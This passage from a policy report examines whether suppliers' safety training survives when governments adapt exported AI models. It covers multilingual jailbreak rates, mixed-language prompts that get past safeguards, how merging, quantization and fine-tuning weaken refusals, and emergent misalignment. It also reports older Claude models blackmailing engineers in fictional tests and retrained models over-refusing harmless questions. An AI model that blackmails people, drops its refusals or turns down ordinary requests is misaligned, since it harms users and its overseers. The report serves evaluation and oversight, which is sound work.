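| Language | Notable result | AI judge disagreed with humans |
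|---|---|---|
| English | Weaker on privacy than the best other language, by about 8 and 14 points | 5% or less |
| Cantonese | Unacceptable answers about as often as in English, on privacy and intellectual property | 5% or less |
| Farsi | More invented or meaningless text; refusals explained less well than in English | 8.9% |
| French | Refusals indirect, because a blunt one would be impolite | 8.3% |
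| Japanese | Only about half of jailbreak answers acceptable for at least one model | 18.9% |
| Kiswahili | The same weakness to jailbreaks; the two models differed by up to 31 points | 5% or less |
| Korean | The same weakness to jailbreaks | 6.7% |
| Malay | Warnings sometimes followed by partial harmful instructions | 5% or less |
| Mandarin Chinese | Warnings sometimes followed by partial harmful instructions | 10.6% |
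| Telugu | The same, with more invented or meaningless text | 15.0% |

Neither the number of speakers nor the amount of text online predicts these results well. Japanese did badly on jailbreaks despite being well-resourced, while the Canadian reviewers found little difference between Cantonese and English. But each language had only one test run and a few reviewers, so small differences between rows mean little.

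The disagreements most often arose when an answer began with a warning but then gave the harmful content anyway, and the AI judge accepted it because of the warning. A ministry that relied on an AI judge for a cheap test in Japanese or Telugu could therefore think its assistant safer than it is. Hawkins and colleagues also used AI judges, but translated the answers back into English first. Cao and colleagues checked one AI judge against another but not against people.

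A ministry also can't simply translate the supplier's test questions, because what counts as a harmful request depends partly on local law. One test prompt involved the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which had already expired in Canada, where the Cantonese reviewers were working.

Patients may also mix languages in one sentence, as people in many African countries ordinarily do. The review of low-resource languages cites a 2025 study by Song and colleagues, in which mixed-language prompts got past the safeguards of two older models in up to 67 percent of cases for GPT-3.5 and up to 40 percent for GPT-4. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training can degrade in languages other than English, especially in mixed or less common ones.

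*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that models refuse fewer harmful requests in languages with less training data, even where their internal activity still separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The cause looks similar to what happens after fine-tuning.

That makes the gap easier to repair. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) retrained open models, including the Swiss public model Apertus, on refusals and harmless answers in many languages. Attacks then succeeded much less often against every model family. The retraining also cut into the models' mathematical ability to some extent and made them refuse more harmless questions that resembled harmful ones. The increase in refusals was slight for Apertus and substantial for Olmo, another open model, though a further round of training reduced it. National developers can therefore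 do this work themselves, if they have the staff and know it is needed.

### Merging and compression

Developers can also adapt a model without new training data by merging it with a related model, which means averaging their weights. They might do this to combine a model that is good at a language with one that is good at medicine. Whether safety training survives depends on what is merged. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B with their own base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions. As the share of the base model grew, scores on a test of toxic language fell to the base models' level, around 43 to 60 percent. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely moved, staying between 60 and 62 percent for Qwen.

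The paper argues that such a merge adds no new risk, because the base model is already public and the merged model is at least as safe. That may be right about a malicious user, who could have taken the base model anyway. For a health ministry, the fair comparison is with the trained model its patients would otherwise have used, and the merged model is less safe than that one. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also describes methods that reverse the damage of fine-tuning by combining model weights.

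*Silent Alarm* (2026) reports that compression, which stores each weight with fewer bits, usually reduces safety but can also strengthen refusals, and that moderate compression to 4 bits sometimes preserves a model's trustworthiness. Compressing further to 3 bits is riskier. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) found that 3-bit models gave biased answers to between 6 and 21 percent of the test questions they had answered without bias before compression. Standard measures of quality did not show the change.

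Operators also compress the working memory a model builds up during a conversation, so that they can serve more users on the same chips. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports that some models suddenly stop refusing harmful requests once compression passes a point that differs from model to model. Perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, again did not reveal the change. An engineer in the ministry's data centre might choose the setting to save money, without anyone regarding it as a change to the model.

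Compression can also undo a buyer's own norms, as it partly did with Perplexity's retrained DeepSeek R1.

### When narrow training changes a model broadly

In all these cases the model becomes more willing to do what someone asks. *Emergent misalignment* is a different failure, in which training on one narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues found it in 2025 by training models to write insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that other researchers have since reproduced it in models of various families and sizes, sometimes by training only a tiny number of added weights. Researchers still disagree about why the bad behavior spreads to unrelated subjects.

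*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a large model, Llama-3.3-70B, on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent and lowered its score on a separate honesty test from 56.3 to 46.2 percent. Adjusting the model's internal activity toward honesty reduced the misaligned rate only to between 21 and 24 percent.

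Many governments will want models for one job, such as explaining tax rules or advising farmers on loans. The main danger for them is flawed training data. The experiments used consistently bad material, and accurate medical answers would probably not have the same effect. But a health ministry might train its assistant on years of helpline transcripts without noticing that staff often gave careless or outdated advice. It would then look for bad medical answers and might find some, but it could miss that the same training had also changed what the assistant told patients about money or the law.

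Narrow training can worsen a model's answers to some questions more than others, so the harm is easy to miss. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicted which questions it would later answer badly. If that holds for more models, a supplier could tell buyers which questions to test.

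Misalignment from local adaptation may also be preventable. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that 27.7 percent of a model's answers were misaligned after narrow training, but none were when the researchers blocked a small set of internal directions during the same training. Blocking a random set of the same size left the rate at 27.5 percent, so the choice of directions mattered. To use this method, a buyer would first have to know which directions to block in its own model.

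### Making safety training last

Several methods help preserve a model's safety training while the buyer fine-tunes it. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) tested ways of teaching a model something new without erasing what it learned earlier, using three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters fine-tuned on mathematics, sentiment and code. The methods preserved safety even when some of the training data were harmful. The best, DER, replays stored examples from earlier training alongside the new ones. *RefusalGuard* protects the parts of the model's internal activity involved in refusals. When models were fine-tuned on mathematics, it kept much more of their safety training than ordinary LoRA did.

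These methods suit a health ministry, which wants to keep the model's refusals and only needs to know how. They don't stop a buyer who wants to remove the refusals, because that buyer won't use the methods. A supplier could include the replay examples in the national language with the weights, at little cost compared with the rest of the package.

If a buyer doesn't want to keep a model's protections, the supplier has to build them in before export. The most promising method is to remove hazardous text from the data used in initial training, so that the model never learns it. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues reported that models trained without text related to biological threats resisted up to 10,000 steps of later training on such text. Anthropic has studied a variant that confines dual-use knowledge to separate modules, which a developer can switch on or off. The supplier of an exported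 open-weight model would have to leave those modules out, since anyone with the weights could presumably switch them back on.

Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data helps with pathogen risks, but it doesn't meet most of a clinic's safety needs. An assistant must know about overdoses to help a nurse, and filtering won't teach it how to answer a suicidal patient. For these cases, the supplier needs training that shapes the model's behaviour and carries over to situations nobody planned for.

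There is some evidence that safety training can carry over to situations unlike those it covered. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on older Claude models that sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing engineers. Training a model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas cut this misbehaviour to about zero, although the training cases looked quite unlike the test. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems behaving well. Training directly on cases like the test improved the score on that test but not on separate audits. So explaining the reasons for good behaviour seems to generalize better than drilling the right answers.

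In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a set of principles before the usual alignment training. Two models that then got identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which principles the documents described. So a supplier's early training can affect what a model learns from later training. Whether this would still hold after a foreign ministry's own training is an open question.

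Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is less hopeful. Writing for Anthropic's interpretability team seven months after Kutasov and colleagues, he reported that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues describe a method that worked on a particular problem and Lindsey describes what usually happens. But if training often fails to carry over to new contexts even for Anthropic, which has full control over its models and a large staff to test them, a buyer has little reason to assume that the same training will carry over to a new language and a new job.

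Neither account addresses fine-tuning by customers. A model that behaves well in unfamiliar situations could still lose that behaviour after further training.

### A test for a real exported package

None of these experiments tested a package that a government had bought and deployed. A convincing test would compare three versions of the same system: the model as the supplier delivered it, the model after the ministry's fine-tuning, and the complete assistant as patients use it, with its compression, instructions and filters. Comparing the first two would show how fine-tuning changed the model's safety. Testing the third would show whether the ministry's own protections make up for any loss.

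All three versions would get the same questions. Native speakers should write them in the national language, including the mixed speech that patients use. The set would need harmful requests and also harmless ones that resemble them, such as the nurse's question about an overdose, because a model that refuses everything isn't safe in a clinic. Psychiatrists would have to set the standard for answers to suicidal patients. Some questions should be unrelated to medicine, to catch emergent misalignment. Native speakers would grade the answers without knowing which version produced them.

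The ministry would also need roughly 770 harmful requests for each version to reliably detect a rise in harmful answers from 1 to 3 percent, more than twice as many as Cao and colleagues used. It would have to test the exact copy that the clinics run, since another copy made with the same recipe can behave very differently. It would also have to repeat the test after each change to that copy, including to its compression.

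*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* adds a useful control, a second copy trained on similar but harmless data. If both copies get worse, fine-tuning itself is the likely cause, and the ministry should look for a gentler method. If only the ministry's copy gets worse, its data is probably the cause.

The ministry should decide in advance what result would keep the assistant out of the clinics. The supplier's safety norms would have transferred if the complete assistant did as well as the original model in the national language and on every kind of question. Regardless of the contract's terms, the norms would have been stripped if the assistant did worse and nobody had chosen the change.

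## Who tests a system after it has been adapted

None of the published American export terms makes anyone responsible for testing an AI system after a foreign buyer has adapted it. Governments have set up testing institutes since 2023, but these mostly examine new models around the time of release, before the health ministry's clinic assistant exists. European law makes companies that modify a model responsible for it only if they retrain it on a very large scale.

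A supplier tests the model as released, but the model may behave quite differently after a ministry retrains it, compresses it and uses it in another language. Language alone can matter. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), an unmodified Llama model gave no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts but gave 35 unsafe answers to 375 prompts in five other languages. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) points out that much evaluation research has focused on models, although people use whole systems. According to Britain's AI Security Institute, government testers agree that someone should evaluate the systems too, but they have not settled on how.

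| Possible tester | What it could examine | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The original, and the adapted copy if it hosts that copy or the buyer shares it | The contract may not pay for it, and its staff may not speak the language |
| Buyer | The complete running system, though not the inside of a closed model | It may have no specialists, and it wants to launch on time |
| Exporter's agency | Whatever the supplier or buyer submits | It looks mainly for threats to its own country |
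| Regional regulator | Models and systems on its own market | Most adaptations are too small to trigger its rules for models |
| International network | Whatever its members agree to test together | It cannot compel anyone to hand over a system |

### The American and British institutes

CAISI, the US testing centre, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate risks to national security, such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. It assesses both American and adversary systems. It could probably test an American model that a foreign ministry had adapted, but its listed tasks do not include this.

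The agency's tasks also include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A presentation by NIST (2026) also lists shaping the international environment to support the adoption of American AI. These goals give the agency a reason to hesitate before reporting that an American assistant gives suicidal patients bad advice in Swahili.

CAISSI also has little spare capacity. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has no permanent leader, and as of 30 September none of its six teams was hiring, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead to altered or muted findings, while others think it might bring the centre more money.

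ABC News also reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research. That may no longer be quite right, because NIST lists draft guidance open for comment until February 2027 and an item on the Chinese model GLM-5.3, whose weights came out in late August. The list also includes assessments of DeepSeek and other Z.ai models, but no title about an American system adapted for a foreign buyer.

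Britain's AI Security Institute is much better equipped. It reports funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and access to leading models before their release. Most of the models it tests are foreign, so in a sense it already tests imports. But tests done before release can't cover the changes a hospital makes to a model a year later.

### Testing bodies in Japan, Korea, Singapore and India

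Japan's AI Safety Institute, founded in 2024 within a government technology agency, publishes guides to evaluation and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). It tested the Chinese model GLM-5.3 as released. South Korea opened its institute at a state electronics research centre in November 2024, and the AI Basic Act has given it a legal basis since January 2026. In January 2025, India announced an institute that divides its work among universities and other partners and emphasises Indian languages and conditions.

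Singapore has come closest to testing localized systems. In late 2024, its media and technology regulator had people from nine Asian countries look for cultural bias in four models. One was SEA-LION, a Southeast Asian model whose later versions adapt American open-weight models. Singapore has also run a pilot in which private testers examined complete applications that companies were already using. A health ministry could copy both methods, though a test for bias would not show whether its clinic assistant still refuses to explain how to poison someone.

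None of these four institutes licenses AI products, so a ministry in any of these countries could probably deploy an adapted assistant without the national institute seeing it.

### The 2025 technology agreements and the network

In September and October 2025 the United States signed Technology Prosperity Deals with Britain, Japan and South Korea. These non-binding memoranda cover several technologies besides AI. The Japanese and Korean deals promote exports of the full AI stack, and all three provide for the American testing centre to cooperate with the partner's institute in areas such as measurement and standards.

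These deals would have been a natural place to promise joint tests of the systems the partners sell. Cooperation on methods may eventually improve such tests, but it doesn't oblige anyone to run them. Washington reportedly paused the British deal in December 2025 over a trade dispute. The two institutes still published their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 the following July, so their technical work doesn't seem to depend on the deal.

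The institutes also cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. India is not on the list, although members planned to meet at its AI summit in February 2026.

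In July the network completed its first best-practice guidance, on automated evaluation of language models. Its members have also jointly tested AI agents for fraud, hacking and leaks of sensitive information. Such tests would be useful to a clinic that lets an AI assistant handle patient records. But the members do not all want the same things from the network. In February, CAISI said it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there.

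Membership also doesn't give a country the means to test for itself. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) classifies Kenya's part in the network's multilingual test as "extractive collaboration". Singapore ran both models on its own platform for all ten languages and led the analysis. Kenya worked on the results but did not choose the models or define the measures. The records don't show that it had direct access to the models or the right to repeat the test. If a Kenyan hospital adapted one of these models, Kenya's institute would still need its own way to test the hospital's copy, even with what it had learned about Kiswahili from the exercise.

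### G42's framework as a copy of American practice

A buyer can adopt foreign safety rules even when no export term requires them. The Emirati company G42 published its Frontier AI Safety Framework in February 2025 with help from METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and SaferAI, a French nonprofit. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists G42 among twelve companies with such a policy, most of them American.

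G42 uses the same method as the American policies. It sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests its models against them throughout their life cycle, and adds safeguards as a model approaches a threshold. It has four levels of safeguards for models in use and four levels of protection against theft. At the second level for models in use, for instance, G42 monitors the model in real time and filters prompts.

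Its thresholds cover fewer dangers than some American ones. They deal with biological threats and offensive hacking, and autonomy and manipulation may be added. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological risks, hacking and loss of control. METR notes that developers' policies also mention autonomous replication and automated AI research.

G42 promises annual external reviews and a transparency report, whereas the leading American developers usually publish test results with each major model. Four G42 executives lead the board that oversees the framework, according to Aletihad. Fast Company Middle East describes one public result, a leaderboard that rates models' risks in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. The leaderboard is evidence that G42 runs tests, but the annual reports would be more informative if G42 disclosed in them whether a bad result had ever delayed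 a model.

Imitation is probably only part of the explanation. In *Another important step in advancing responsible AI to serve the world* (2024), G42 says it is adopting Microsoft's responsible AI policies in connection with their partnership and "the commitments made to the U.S. and UAE governments". The policies cover the design and use of applications, safety plans for training and deployment, and red teaming. A joint compliance committee meets every quarter.

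This is the best public evidence that safety norms for models travelled with an American deal. It also gives some indication of what "responsible" means in the two companies' unpublished Assurance Agreement. But the evidence is the companies' own announcement, which includes no test results and no account of what happens when one of their customers adapts a model.

G42 also adapts models itself, and built Nanda, a Hindi model, on Meta's Llama. A threshold for biological weapons would not catch a model that answers a suicidal patient badly in Hindi. Rose reports in *Abu Dhabi’s G42 and Microsoft launch Responsible AI Foundation* that G42, Microsoft and an Abu Dhabi university have set up a foundation that was to write guidance for health care and other fields. Such guidance could help catch these failures if someone turned it into a test.

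### When EU law makes the modifier responsible

The European Union can impose norms on foreign suppliers because they want to sell there. Its AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". The provider must then evaluate the model, test it against attacks, reduce the risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, whereas the American and British institutes depend on companies' consent. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine providers.

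Buyers outside Europe may benefit, because a supplier is unlikely to evaluate only the copies it sells to Europeans. But the supplier's duty doesn't extend to testing every system that others build on its model.

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 deal with companies that modify someone else's model. A modifier becomes the provider of the modified model if its own training uses more than a third of the operations that went into the original:

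C_modification > C_original / 3

For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is therefore 10^25. If the modifier does not know the original figure and the model poses systemic risk, the guidelines use a third of 10^25 instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

A common estimate of the operations in training is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the pieces of words a model processes. If the original model has 400 billion parameters, 3 × 10^25 operations correspond to 12.5 trillion tokens, and the ministry would become responsible only if it trained on more than about 4.2 trillion.

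| Adaptation of the 400-billion-parameter model | Tokens processed | Operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three passes over 5,000 clinic conversations of 1,000 tokens each | 15 million | 3.6 × 10^19 | 0.0004% |
| Further training on a large collection of text in the national language | 100 billion | 2.4 × 10^23 | 2.4% |
| Training that just reaches the threshold | 4.2 trillion | 10^25 | 100% |

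In experiments by Cao and colleagues, retraining on as few as 1,600 harmless examples badly weakened some models' refusals. Adaptations that small fall far below the EU's threshold, which is based on how much computing the modifier used. Computing use is a poor guide to whether the refusals still work. However, a company can calculate it in advance, and the threshold spares small firms duties meant for the largest developers. It may also catch retraining on a scale that could add dangerous new abilities.

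The figure is set in guidelines rather than in the AI Act, so the Commission can change it without new legislation. For a clinic, a better trigger might be any change to the weights of a model that advises patients. The clinic would then have to run a short test instead of taking on a large developer's full duties.

The Act also sets duties, which start later, for high-risk systems such as software that decides which emergency patients to treat first. A company that substantially modifies such a system can become responsible for it, however little computing power it used. These rules would probably cover the clinic assistant if it sorts emergency patients, but they may not if it only gives general information about medicines.

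### What the Paris Call promises

On 9 November 2026 a group of governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The text, published in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits the signatories to safety standards that national authorities set or recognize, with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". The developers themselves make a weaker promise to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in keeping with existing practices. Under that wording, a developer could easily call a test it dislikes inappropriate.

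The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), has six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. The Dutch government's list, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral are on both lists, while Sakana AI, a Japanese company, is only on the first. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026), so neither of the main exporting governments is even politically bound by the declaration. The UAE is on neither list, but it signed a separate declaration on child safety, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026).

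Stanciuc adds that the Call sets no shared limits on risk, and that CeSIA, a French safety group, thinks it is too weak. For a health ministry, the larger gap is that the Call is about frontier models and dangers such as hacking, weapons and loss of control. The phrase "across the model lifecycle" might cover a model that a customer has adapted, but the text doesn't specify who would test it. Developers acknowledge the risk of people removing a model's safeguards but don't promise any particular measure against it.

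The most useful commitment for buyers may be to publish findings in a standard format and create a public repository, which could include testing tools and red-teaming methods. If the signatories include material in many languages, a ministry would not have to develop its tests from scratch.

### What a buyer needs to test for itself

The ministry first needs access to the exact system its patients will use, including the filters and instructions. If the supplier hosts the model, the contract should give the ministry a fixed version to test and advance notice of updates. It should also state that testers may send harmful requests, because the supplier's monitoring might otherwise flag them as abusers and close their account.

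Staffing is less of an obstacle than Britain's inspection of Huawei or the UAE's nuclear regulator might suggest. Suppose two native speakers grade each answer to 770 harmful requests, for the original model, the fine-tuned model and the complete assistant, and spend five minutes on each:

770 × 3 × 2 × 5 minutes = 385 hours

That is just under ten weeks of work for one person, or two weeks for five. Regrading only the complete assistant after an update would take about 128 hours. Harmless requests and the psychiatrists' review would take additional time. Between full tests, the ministry could run a quick automatic check like the one in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, which took about two hours on a consumer computer. That check relied on machine translation and an AI judge, so it could miss failures that a native speaker would catch.

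The ministry should not try to test everything. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports a warning from Britain's institute that the most informative evaluations of hacking ability may be expensive. The ministry could ask a larger institute to test its altered copy for hacking ability, and spend its own effort on language, medicine and local law.

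The ministry should keep some of its test questions secret so that no supplier can train a model to pass the test. It could exchange other questions with countries that share the language.

Finally, the ministry needs the right to publish what it finds. A supplier may reasonably ask for time to fix a dangerous flaw first, but the contract should set a limit, such as 60 days, and let the ministry warn other buyers of the same model immediately. The ministry also has reasons to hide a bad result, especially after a minister has announced the launch. The testers should therefore be able to publish without approval from the officials who bought the system.
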